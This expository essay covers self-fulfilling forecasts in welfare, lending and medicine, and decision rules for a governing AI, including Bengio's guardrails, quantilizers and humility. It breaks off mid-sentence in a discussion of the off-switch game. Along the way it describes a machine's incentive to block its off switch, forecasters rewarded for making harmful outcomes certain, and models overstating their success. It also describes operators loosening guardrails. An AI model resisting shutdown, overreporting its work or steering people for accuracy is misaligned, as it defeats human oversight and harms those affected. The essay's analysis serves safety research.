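Suppose an agency treats people whose forecast risk of failing is at least 50% in a way that makes 90% of them fail, perhaps by stopping their payments. It treats everyone else so that only 10% fail. If the agency forecasts a 90% risk for a group of people, 90% of them fail, but if it forecasts 10% for the same people, only 10% do. For 1,000 people, the choice of forecast determines whether 900 or 100 fail, yet both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score, 0.09.

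Such a forecaster can even seem to know people well. Suppose the 1,000 people are identical in every relevant respect, and it tosses a coin to decide who gets 90% and who gets 10%. About 450 people in the first group fail and 50 in the second, so half fail overall. The forecaster's R² is then

1 − 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.64

This score is far above the best score in the Fragile Families Challenge, about 0.2, although the forecaster used no information about anybody. An auditor with only the forecasts and outcomes would find excellent calibration and discrimination.

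*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives a medical example. A model forecasts that a patient will probably die, the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. Similarly, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

A similar loop may occur in employment offices. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* describes offices where caseworkers see each person's forecast risk of long-term unemployment and decide who gets a limited number of training places. Some caseworkers would favour the people at highest risk, while others would consider that a waste and favour people at moderate risk. If the second group prevails, people with high forecast risk get no training and stay unemployed, which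 confirms the forecasts. Officials could then mistake the forecasts' accuracy for evidence that nothing would have helped.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and three co-authors turned these examples into a general theory in 2020, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. The central idea is a "distribution map", D, which takes a predictor f and returns D(f), the data that arise once somebody uses f. Let Risk(h, D(f)) be the average error of a predictor h on the data that f causes. Then

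f is stable if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(h, D(f)) for every alternative h

f is optimal if Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(h, D(h)) for every alternative h

When a predictor is stable, no alternative has a lower error on the data that the stable predictor caused. An optimal predictor's error on the data it causes is no higher than the error any alternative would have on the data that alternative would cause.

A stable forecast is not always optimal. Suppose that 20% of the well-treated people in the threshold example fail, instead of 10%. Forecasts of 20% and 90% are both stable, because each matches the results it produces. But the Brier score is 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so only the 90% forecast is optimal. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and using the 90% forecast leads to nine in ten people failing.

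Developers can check stability using only the data they have. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking optimality would require knowing how every other predictor would perform on the data it would create. Repeated retraining usually leads to a stable predictor if the world reacts smoothly enough, but which one it reaches can depend on the starting point. An agency that starts with files in which 90% of people failed will fit a 90% forecast, apply the harsh treatment and collect more files of the same kind, which give it no reason to try a 20% forecast.

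### Perdomo's theorems on calibrated forecasts

In 2025 Perdomo answered the question that the 1954 proofs had left open. He showed that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts affect the outcomes. The condition he uses is

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c on a chosen list. The expectation is over the outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions bring about. Each test gives more weight to certain people or certain forecasts, so the condition requires the forecaster's errors to average out almost to zero under every weighting. A list with only one constant test requires just that the average forecast match the average outcome. Longer lists give multicalibration.

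The proof relies on algorithms that make one forecast at a time and learn each outcome before the next forecast. Some of these keep their accumulated errors small even if an adversary sees every forecast and then picks the outcome to make those errors large. People who react to forecasts can't cause larger errors than such an adversary could, so the errors stay small for them too. One algorithm gives more weight to past errors from similar people and similar forecasts, then picks the probability at which the weighted errors cancel out. After n cases, the finished predictor makes each new person's forecast with one of the algorithm's n earlier versions, chosen at random.

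The theorem allows outcomes to jump suddenly as forecasts change, which matters because agencies often act on thresholds. It does assume that a forecast may change a person's outcome but not their recorded characteristics or who turns up. Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example that breaks this assumption, in which a family buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. The theorem also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own characteristics and forecast, which isn't true when 1,000 people compete for 100 training places. And the forecaster has to see the outcomes, so the method is easier to use for missed appointments than for events that take two years to unfold.

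"Efficiently" is also used here in its mathematical sense. For 100 tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound for one algorithm limits the error to about 0.21 after 10,000 cases and 0.02 after a million. This is a worst-case bound, so real errors may be much smaller. But each test averages over the whole population, so a group that makes up 1% of it can add at most 0.01 to the error, even if every forecast about its members is completely wrong.

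The more serious weakness is that such forecasts may look accurate when they are not. Suppose the housing agency helps only families whose forecast chance of falling behind is at least 50%, and that 20% of the families it helps fall behind, compared with 80% of the others. No single forecast for all the families is right. A forecast of 50% or more brings help, so the true rate is 20% and the forecast is too high. A forecast below 50% brings no help, so the true rate is 80% and the forecast is too low. The 1954 argument doesn't apply because the true rate jumps at the 50% threshold. But the forecaster can give half of the families 49.9% and the other half 50%. Half of all the families then fall behind, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated when rounded to the nearest percentage point, even though the true rate is 80% in the first group and 20% in the second.

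The tests in Perdomo's results for this algorithm must change smoothly with the forecast, so they can't distinguish 49.9% from 50% either. The forecaster has accidentally run a randomised experiment, so anyone who compared families given the two forecasts would discover that help works extremely well. Instead, the agency has a calibrated tool and leaves half of the families without help.

Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely when the forecast is higher. A forecaster that mixes forecasts of 50% with forecasts very slightly above 50% passes every smooth test, but its Brier score is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a fair coin toss. A forecaster that always said 0% would score 0.01, because the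 event would then happen only 1% of the time, and one that always said 100% would score the same. The calibrated forecaster has about the worst error possible in this setting, while the two best forecasters are accurate because their forecasts make the outcome almost certain.

### Accuracy as an incentive to steer

Perdomo presents this as a shortcoming of calibration, since a forecaster can become more accurate by shaping events. It is also a reason to be wary of rewarding accuracy in a system with power over people. If the event in his example is a death, the forecaster that prevents nearly all deaths is no more accurate than the one that causes them.

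The incentive comes from p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the predicted outcome. Forecasters ordinarily can't change this part of the expected Brier score, but a governing AI can, because the treatment that follows its forecast affects p. This part is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. A system that minimises the whole score therefore has an incentive to make people's lives more predictable, whether they turn out well or badly.

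Bad outcomes may often be easier to guarantee than good ones. If an agency stops a poor tenant's benefits, the tenant will almost certainly miss the rent, but no amount of support makes it nearly certain that the tenant will find a job. In that case, the agency's predictions would be more accurate if it chose the harsher treatment.

The strength of this incentive depends on how developers train and choose the system. Changing people can't improve the score of a model fitted to old files, because the outcomes have already happened. The incentive appears when forecasts are scored on what happens after the system has acted on those forecasts. This would happen with reinforcement learning on live cases, or if an agency tried five vendors' tools for a year and renewed the contract of the most accurate. Even if no vendor intended harm, a tool could win the contract because its forecasts of high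 risk trigger treatment that makes failure almost certain.

Developers could instead reward the system for good outcomes, as Perdomo and others have proposed, but its forecasts may then differ from its best estimates. Zezulka and Genin imagine modellers who want more unemployed women in Graz to get training. The modellers know that the city's caseworkers favour people at moderate risk, so they label more of the women as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the change, suspect that the tool understates risk and start reserving places for people forecast to be at low risk, who are more often men. A forecast designed to produce a particular decision is also of little use to officials who disagree about what the decision should achieve.

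### Missing outcomes

Measuring calibration and accuracy requires outcomes, and decisions often prevent the relevant ones from happening. As with detained defendants, nobody learns whether the applicants a bank refuses would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak note that lending decisions can leave only approved loans in a bank's later training data. Some groups may shrink in the data with each round of training until they disappear.

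The bank therefore learns from only one kind of mistake. Suppose its model gives self-employed applicants a 40% chance of default when the true figure is 10%, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. It never lends to them, so it never learns that the estimate is too high. If the model had instead estimated 10% when the true figure was 40%, the bank would have lent to them, lost money and corrected the model. Courts deciding bail have the same problem, because they can find out that a forecast was wrong only for defendants they release.

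Some information is missing even when an outcome is on file. Let Y₁ be what happens to a person if the agency acts, and Y₀ what happens if it doesn't. If D is 1 when it acts and 0 when it doesn't, the file contains

Y = D × Y₁ + (1 − D) × Y₀

which is only ever one of the two. A model trained on Y learns what happens to people under the treatment that officials have usually given them.

Zezulka and Genin illustrate the danger with a case based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model for predicting deaths learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, even though both illnesses affect the lungs. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The files recorded how these patients fared with that care (Y₁), but a doctor deciding whether to send one home needs to know how the patient would fare without it (Y₀). A hospital that used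 the model to admit only high-risk patients would have sent the asthmatics home. Tests on past data would have missed the problem because the forecasts were accurate for patients who received the usual care. The resulting deaths would have exposed this mistake, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk would have continued to look correct.

### Modelling the reaction in advance

One remedy is to predict how people will respond to a forecast and publish the number that will be correct after they respond. This works well when the forecast mainly serves to inform its readers. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested. Those drivers would be better off with travel times that already allowed for the congestion.

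When officials use a forecast to distribute help, the same method can entrench bad outcomes. Zezulka and Genin return to the asthmatic patients. If the model forecasts a high risk, doctors give intensive care, the patients survive and the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts a low risk, doctors send the patients home, too many die and the forecast is wrong again. A middling forecast might confuse the doctors enough to produce middling results. It would then be accurate, but only because patients received worse care than the hospital could provide, and the housing agency's 50% forecast has the same fault.

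Performative risk control, the step-by-step method for lenders from Li and colleagues, accounts for applicants' reactions only to set a safety margin that keeps losses below a limit. In their simulated test, applicants lowered their apparent risk by 30 percentage points whenever that would get them automatic approval. The limit was that no more than 30% of all applicants should be automatically approved and then fall seriously behind on payments. The method stayed within this limit whenever the safety margin was large enough, and also with some smaller margins.

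A larger margin means smaller steps and more rounds of lending. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may sometimes return only the safest setting, which for a lender means approving no loans automatically. The method limits only the harm that the loss function measures, so a limit on bad loans does nothing for people whom the lender wrongly refuses.

The method also runs into the missing-outcomes problem. Before loosening the threshold, it estimates the losses this would cause, which requires data on whether people just beyond the present threshold would repay. The simulation used a public dataset that recorded this for everyone, but a real lender would have it only for those who got a loan some other way, such as after a human review.

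### Random exceptions

An agency can learn the outcomes it is missing by making random exceptions to its rule. If the bank lends to 200 self-employed applicants chosen at random from those it would refuse, and their true default rate is 10%, about 20 of them will default. The bank will then know the rate to within about four percentage points, which is easily enough to show that 40% was wrong. If 40% was right, the bank will have made about 80 bad loans to find out.

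Testing a forecast does much more harm when the risk falls on other people. If a court released 200 defendants who were correctly forecast to have a 40% chance of committing a violent offence, it could expect about 80 of them to commit one, and the victims would not have agreed to take part. Yet if the true rate was 10%, the existing rule would be detaining 180 people out of every 200 for offences they would not have committed. A court could limit the danger by randomising release only for defendants close to its threshold, but it would then learn little about those with much higher forecasts.

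Random selection does the least harm when an agency has to turn people away anyway. If 300 similar people apply for 100 training places, a lottery gives each the same chance and lets the agency compare those who got training with those who didn't. But the agency has to follow up the 200 people it turned away, which many programmes have little reason to do.

### A separate forecast for each action

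With this kind of data, a system can forecast what will happen under each available action instead of giving one overall risk. Zezulka and Genin argue that a single overall risk is ambiguous to someone who has to act on it. "This worker is at high risk" could mean that the worker will probably stay unemployed unless the office helps, or that they will stay unemployed whatever it does. Suppose two workers each have a 70% risk without training, but training would lower one's risk to 65% and the other's to 30%. An office that sees only the 70% figures can't tell which worker would benefit more from training.

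Separate forecasts also help people who disagree about goals, because the forecasts don't depend on which goal the office adopts. In an earlier analysis of Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that offices had been less likely to assign high-risk workers to the most effective programmes, although those workers stood to gain the most. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall. Caseworkers who wanted to help the worst-off and those who wanted to use places efficiently therefore had little reason to disagree, but they couldn't have learned this from a single risk score.

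Kim and Perdomo prove a general version of this advantage. A single model that predicts the outcomes of each action can support near-best decisions for a list of goals, including contradictory ones, without retraining. This holds even if the real causes of the outcomes are too complicated to model. However, their learning method needs data in which every action was assigned at random, and their framework doesn't cover cases where people change their records to influence the forecast.

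Most agencies have only ordinary files, in which officials chose the actions for their own reasons. Statisticians can still estimate the effect of each action if the files contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, but that condition is hard to meet. For example, a caseworker may give a training place to someone who seemed determined at the interview. If nobody recorded that determination, the model's estimate of the training's effect will include the effect of the determination.

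Zezulka and Genin also assume that a forecast changes only which action the agency takes, not how well the action works. They consider this realistic if the person who reads the forecast doesn't deliver the treatment and anyone who tells the patient or worker does so sensitively. In a small benefit office, the same caseworker might read the forecast and deliver the training. If training is forecast as likely to succeed, the caseworker may put in less effort, which would change the effect the forecast was supposed to predict. Files also contain outcomes only for actions that have been tried, so an office that has never offered childcare can't learn from its records whether childcare would have got claimants back to work.

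## How a probability becomes an action

An agency with a good forecast for each available action still has to choose which action to take. The choice depends on how much good the action would do if the forecast is right and how much harm it would do if the forecast is wrong. An accurate estimate of its own uncertainty can restrain a system only if the system uses that estimate when weighing these benefits and harms.

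### The threshold for intervening

Let p be the probability that a forecast is right, B the benefit of intervening if it is, and C the harm of intervening if it isn't. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of intervening is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive only when

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 10 and C = 30, the threshold is 0.75. At p = 0.7, intervening has an expected value of 7 − 9 = −2, so the system should not intervene. A system that rounds 70% up to certainty calculates a value of +10 and intervenes. Over 1,000 such cases, it predicts a total gain of 10,000, but it does good in 700 cases and harm in 300, for a total of −2,000.

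Overconfidence does damage here only when it moves a forecast across the threshold. With these payoffs, a system that states 95% when the true probability is 85% still makes the right choice, because acting is justified at either probability. If the harm rises to 90, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the same error leads the system to take an action with an expected value of −5. Drastic actions therefore require accurate probabilities near the top of the scale, where overconfident systems put too many of their forecasts. In Kaddour's software tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate for its finished work and achieved 22%. If each success were worth 10 and each failure −30, accepting all that work would appear to gain 0.8 per task but would actually lose 21.2.

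The formula also gives the ratio of harm to benefit that any cut-off implies. An agency that stops payments at a 20% chance of fraud is treating the harm to an honest claimant as a quarter of the benefit of stopping a dishonest one. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a cut-off of about 91%. Officials who favour 20% and 91% may agree on every forecast, so better calibration won't settle their dispute. A tool that outputs only flags hides the dispute, because whoever set its cut-off has already chosen the ratio.

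### What a trial is worth

The threshold assumes that the agency has to act now or never. Often it can start with something smaller. At p = 0.8, an immediate and irreversible act is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Now let the agency run a trial that reveals whether the forecast is right, and intervene only if it is. The trial costs 1 in the good cases, perhaps because help arrives later, and nothing in the bad ones. Its value is

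0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

The difference of 5.2 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, minus the loss from the delay. The trial remains better than immediate action until p reaches about 0.97. It is worthwhile even at p = 0.7, where its value is 6.3 and that of immediate action is −2.

A system that rounds 80% up to 100% compares a certain 10 with a certain 9, so it skips the trial. Overconfidence therefore both makes a bad act look good and makes checking look like a waste of time.

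If the trial harms people the forecast is wrong about, by an amount d, its value falls to 7.2 − 0.2d, which is no better than acting at once when d reaches 26. A trial's reversibility has to be measured by what happens to the person. An agency might regard a two-week suspension of payments as reversible because it can refund the money. A family with savings might agree, but a family without any could lose its home in those two weeks, and the refund wouldn't restore it.

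The loss from delay can also be greater than 1. In this example, waiting is the better choice until it forfeits three quarters of the benefit, which could easily happen if a child is in immediate danger. A trial also has to reveal something useful, and no pilot scheme could have revealed to an agency that Bella's father would die. A trial can even make the forecast it is meant to test come true, as when suspending a payment makes a tenant miss the rent.

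Developers have included some of this reasoning in the instructions they write for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions during autonomous work, because a pause for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Since waiting for people takes time, it also suggests making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue.

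A guideline of this kind works only if the model correctly identifies destructive acts. *AI Safety* (2026), a proposal rather than a developer's rule, describes a check outside the acting system. For example, when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, a separate predictor estimates the consequences. Fixed criteria then determine whether the installation proceeds, needs further verification or human approval, or is replaced by a safer fallback.

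### The optimizer's curse

A governing AI would usually compare many possible policies. If it picks the one with the highest estimated value, that estimate will tend to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name.

If a system compares ten worthless policies, it will probably overestimate the one it picks. Suppose its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the system picks the policy with the highest estimate, which averages 1.54 even though the policy is worth nothing. This overestimate grows with the number of policies considered, from an average of 0.85 with three to about 2 with thirty.

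The overestimate shrinks when some options really are better than others. If three options lie one unit apart in true value, the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and the system picks the best option 73% of the time. At two units apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper reported the two overestimates as only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

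In a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the winner's value and need not involve a bad decision. If all estimates are equally noisy and the agency has to adopt one policy, the policy with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The over-estimate can lead to a bad decision when the system compares the winner with a fixed standard, such as the cost of the policy or the option of leaving people alone. If a policy costs 1 to adopt, a single worthless policy has a 16% chance of seeming worth it, while the best-looking of ten has an 82% chance.

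### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", mixes each estimate with what the system expected before it saw the data:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the typical size of an estimate's error, and τ is how widely the true values of such policies vary. If those values rarely differ much, τ is small and the system heavily discounts a very high estimate.

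When the prior average is 0 and both τ and σ are 1, w is one half. The best of ten estimates then averages 2.18, and the true value of the policy behind it averages 1.09, which matches the adjusted estimate. Shrinkage can also change which policy ranks first. A barely tested policy with an estimate of 2 and an error of 2 ranks above a well-tested one with an estimate of 1.2 and an error of 0.5 before the adjustment, but below it afterwards, when their estimates shrink to 0.4 and 0.96.

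All this assumes the system has the right prior. If it sets τ to 1 when all ten policies are worthless, it shrinks the winner's estimate from 1.54 to 0.77, and the policy still looks useful. If it sets τ to 0.5 when the truth is 1, it cuts the winner's estimate to 0.44 and turns down a policy that costs 1 and is worth 1.09. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each option its own scale of variation, which should make an exceptional policy's estimate less likely to be shrunk as heavily as the ordinary ones. But somebody still has to choose the prior for those scales.

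Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated randomised experiments and found that no correction was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimates did well at picking the best treatment. Corrections helped predict how the winner would perform when the treatments were similar, but could make those predictions worse when the treatments differed a lot. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, so an agency that demands strong evidence before it changes anything may reject a policy that would have helped.

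### Calibrated forecasts that promise imaginary gains

A system can accidentally exploit more than random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a policy can look beneficial when it isn't, even if the model behind it is accurate, stable and well calibrated. In an invented example, a government has placed 800 refugees at random, three quarters of them in city A. Wherever they live, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 find work. The model's only input is whether a person's group "matches" the city.

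| Placement | Refugees | Found work | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 in city A | 300 | 210 | 60% |
| Group 1 in city B | 100 | 70 | 40% |
| Group 2 in city A | 300 | 90 | 40% |
| Group 2 in city B | 100 | 30 | 60% |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Of the 400 people with a forecast of 60%, 240 found work, and of the 400 with a forecast of 40%, 160 did. A system that maximises employment would send all of group 1 to city A and all of group 2 to city B. It would forecast 480 jobs, up from 400. The real number would still be 400, because the city makes no difference. The forecasts were calibrated for the old mix of placements, which the new policy would change.

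Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two used a model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. They then built an artificial refugee dataset in which no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still showed employment gains of around 60%, while published studies of real refugee matching reported gains of 22% to 75%.

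A more reliable check uses only the refugees who were placed by chance where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to the rarer placements. In the invented case, the 210 workers from group 1 in city A count 4/3 times each and the 30 from group 2 in city B count four times each. That gives 280 + 120 = 400 jobs, so the check correctly shows no gain. It works only if past decisions were partly random, and it becomes very imprecise when there are many possible placements.

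*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), by the team that did the original refugee-matching research, applied this method and several variants to American data and found gains similar to the team's earlier ones. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) then reported a positive result from an experiment. Refugee matching therefore seems to work, but the first method used to show this could have produced a large estimated gain even if matching didn't work. A governing AI that used its own forecasts to assess its own policies could likewise find large gains from policies that didn't work.

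### Judging an act by its worst plausible result

A system can allow for a faulty model by considering several models and preparing for the worst of them. Under this worst-case rule, it calculates the value of each act under every model it treats as plausible, then picks the act whose lowest value is highest.

If five models estimate the chance that a forecast is right at 60%, 85%, 95%, 97% and 98%, the average is 87%. With the earlier payoffs of 10 and 30, intervening is worth 4.8 at that average but −6 under the most pessimistic model, so an AI following the worst-case rule doesn't intervene. Unlike averaging, the rule takes account of disagreement between models, but it gives a poor model as much influence as a good one.

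Worst-case reasoning can also favour intervening in people's lives. Imagine a child-protection agency for which removing a child from home does 10 units of harm, and leaving a child in a dangerous home does 100. The agency has two models of the risk. It gives a 90% chance to the one that puts the danger at 1%, and a 10% chance to the one that puts it at 15%. The average danger is 2.4%, so leaving the child at home does 2.4 units of harm on average, compared with 10 for removal. But if the second model is right, leaving the child does 15 units of harm on average, so the worst-case rule removes the child. If the agency instead counts only harm that it causes itself, it never removes anyone, even from homes that are almost certainly dangerous. A designer who wants a "cautious" system has to decide whose harm it should guard against and which choice that harm comes from.

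### Bengio's proposal

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a worst-case rule that an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause a major harm, such as a death. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts such a harm, the AI will reject the action without knowing which hypothesis is correct.

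Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unidentified member has the right theory. A majority could outvote that member, but the most alarming prediction on the committee can never understate the risk. Some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so their procedure first narrows the committee:

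1. The system updates the probability of each theory on the data and ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning its own probability plus that of every theory ranked above it.
3. It takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives to the proposed action.
4. It rejects the action if that probability is above a fixed limit.

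An agency might use this to decide whether to suspend a family's payments, where the harm is that the family loses its home and the limit is 5%. (The figures are again illustrative.)

| Theory | Probability | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Q | 25% | 29% | 0.5% |
| R | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| S | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| T | 1% | 1% | 90% |

With α at 0.2, the system keeps only P and Q, finds a maximum risk of 0.5% and allows the suspension. With α at 0.05, it also keeps R and rejects the suspension. If it averaged over all five theories, it would estimate a 3.9% risk and allow the suspension. The same evidence and limit can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on which theories count as plausible.

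Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the probability the system initially gave the true theory, that theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% assurance about a true theory that started at one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005. But the list would then include extremely improbable theories, and for almost any action at least one of them is likely to predict disaster.

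Their experiment shows this paralysis on a small scale. In each run, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times to collect rewards, but a reward above a certain size counted as an explosion and ended the run. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averaged over all theories. The test also shows how risk accumulates under a modest limit. With a 10% risk at each step, an agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps, and a benefit agency makes far more than 25 decisions.

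That experiment included the true theory among the candidates. Bengio considers a missing hypothesis the really serious danger, because the AI can then be confidently wrong about harm. Searching the AI's most probable hypotheses won't reveal the missing one, since the AI gives it almost no probability. He suggests including every theory that people have put forward, for example in the scientific literature, so that the AI overlooks only theories that people have overlooked too.

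That still leaves a lot uncovered for a governing AI. For example, no scientific paper mentions that a particular office has been posting letters to old addresses. If none of the system's theories includes that possibility, none predicts that punishing people for missed deadlines would hurt people who never got a letter. More data may not help, as with false certainty under misspecification. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that nobody can confirm the true theory is included without already knowing that the AI's picture of the world is adequate, which is most of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The paper treats this as a precise account of the remaining work, not a refutation.

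*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the proposal that handles inaction better. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it abstains. If a family has a 30% risk of losing its home when the agency does nothing and a 20% risk when it steps in, an absolute limit of 5% would block the help. The comparison would allow it because the odds of harm fall from 0.43 to 0.25.

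The same design also gives the predictor no incentive to steer people towards outcomes that are easy to predict, because its training never rewards it for the consequences of its forecasts. The paper's safety theorem covers only harms that require very large errors or many coordinated ones, of the kind that hidden goals might produce. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, the kind involved in most of the cases so far.

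### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how hard a system searches for the best action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a human official might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 10%.

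A quantilizer limits the damage from a mistaken measure of value. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times as likely as the official to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most ten times the official's. Suppose an official is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 responses to a family in debt, and one response does 1,000 units of harm that the system's measure of value leaves out. The official's expected harm is 1. If the harmful response ranks first, a maximiser picks it every time, for an expected harm of 1,000, while the quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred, for an expected harm of 10.

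*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for agents that learn from rewards, some of which are false. If at most 0.1% of situations have a false reward, a quantilizing agent loses at most about 6% of the possible reward on average. The ordinary learning agents in the same analysis could lose nearly all of the possible reward, because they find the false reward and keep collecting it.

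Quantilizers have an advantage over Bengio's rule because they don't need a list of everything that could go wrong, but they do need a safe starting collection. If officials have always treated one group harshly, a quantilizer inherits the harsh responses and may choose them up to ten times as often. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The family example suggests one reason this could concern an agency with many cases, since a 1% risk of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions. Making q larger lowers the risk, but the quantilizer then does little better than the officials it imitates. Because it chooses at random, two families in identical circumstances may also get different treatment.

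### Acting alone on one's own estimate

These rules all apply to a single decision-maker. In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel suggests designing a superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI recognises a significant chance that those who disagree with it are right. Schwitzgebel compares it to a philosophy professor who could out-argue any undergraduate about Kant but still accepts that a student may have the better interpretation. The AI could keep itself humble by imagining another superintelligence with the opposite view.

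A cautious AI tests an intervention on a small scale, waits to see how people react, and often doesn't do what it thinks best if that would be disruptive. A multilateral AI seeks support from others, including people and AI systems with different goals, before it acts, and doesn't manipulate them to get it.

The argument for multilateralism is that standard decision theory turns everyone into "a decider for the world". If one person's action is enough to cause an outcome, a single dissenter can cause it even when 99% of people think it is a mistake. The arithmetic resembles that of the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten agents independently estimate the value of a policy whose true value is −1, with a standard error of 1. Each agent has a 16% chance of thinking the policy is beneficial. The chance that the policy is imposed is 82% if any one agent can impose it, but about 0.2% if at least six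 must agree.

Requiring too much agreement can block good policies. If a policy's true value is +1, at least six of the ten agents will approve it about 99% of the time. But if each agent has a veto, the policy passes only 18% of the time. Under Bengio's rule, any plausible hypothesis can similarly block an action, which helps explain why the rule is prone to paralysis.

The benefit of consulting others also depends on whether they make different mistakes. Ten AI advisers with the same blind spot are little better than one, and the models in Kaddour's tests were usually wrong when they agreed. Human advisers may know things that no model does, but an AI that is much better at arguing could win their approval without improving its plan, even if it did not intend to manipulate them.

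Schwitzgebel thinks designers could probably build in such humility, but he doesn't describe how. He cites Edmund Burke's preference for gradual change and the ancient Daoists' respect for letting things be, and imagines an AI that views people as a nature lover views wild animals. A reader objected that an AI with this attitude could end up invisibly managing people for their own good, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Leaving things alone would also be a strange policy for a benefit office, because people go hungry if nobody acts.

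### Caution under competition

In the earlier example, the trial was worth 7.2 and immediate action was worth 2, but those values assume a decision-maker that bears all the harm of its mistakes. If a vendor collects the whole benefit and bears only a share s of the harm, acting immediately is worth 8 − 6s to it, while the trial is still worth 7.2. The vendor therefore does better by skipping the trial whenever s is below about 13%. For a company that earns a fee for each correct accusation of fraud and owes nothing to people it wrongly accuses, s is zero.

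In that market, a company that runs trials will lose contracts to one that doesn't, even if both have equally good forecasts and know it. Compensation for wrongly accused claimants, or penalties, would reverse this without any change to the software if they raised s above 13%. At full liability, the trial is worth 5.2 more to the vendor than acting at once, the same as its advantage to everyone combined.

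Bengio expects economic and military pressure to keep pushing AI forward whether or not anyone has made it safe. The same pressure could weaken his guardrail, because whoever runs the system can raise α or the limit on harm. In the example of the family's payments, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the guardrail permit an action it would have refused, and an operator could make that change in a minute if refusals became expensive.

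## When a system should leave the decision to people

The decision rules described so far restrain a system's choices but still let the system make them. Deference gives the choice to a person, and a machine with a task to finish may have a reason to avoid that. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even if nobody programmed the machine to protect itself, blocking its off switch helps it finish any task it can't complete while off.

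### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the model, a machine is considering an act whose value to a person is U. The machine aims to do what is best for that person, but only the person knows U. It can act without asking, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the act and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the machine off.

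A rational person approves the act when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, so the result of waiting is U or 0, whichever is larger. The three choices are therefore worth

act: E[U]

switch off: 0

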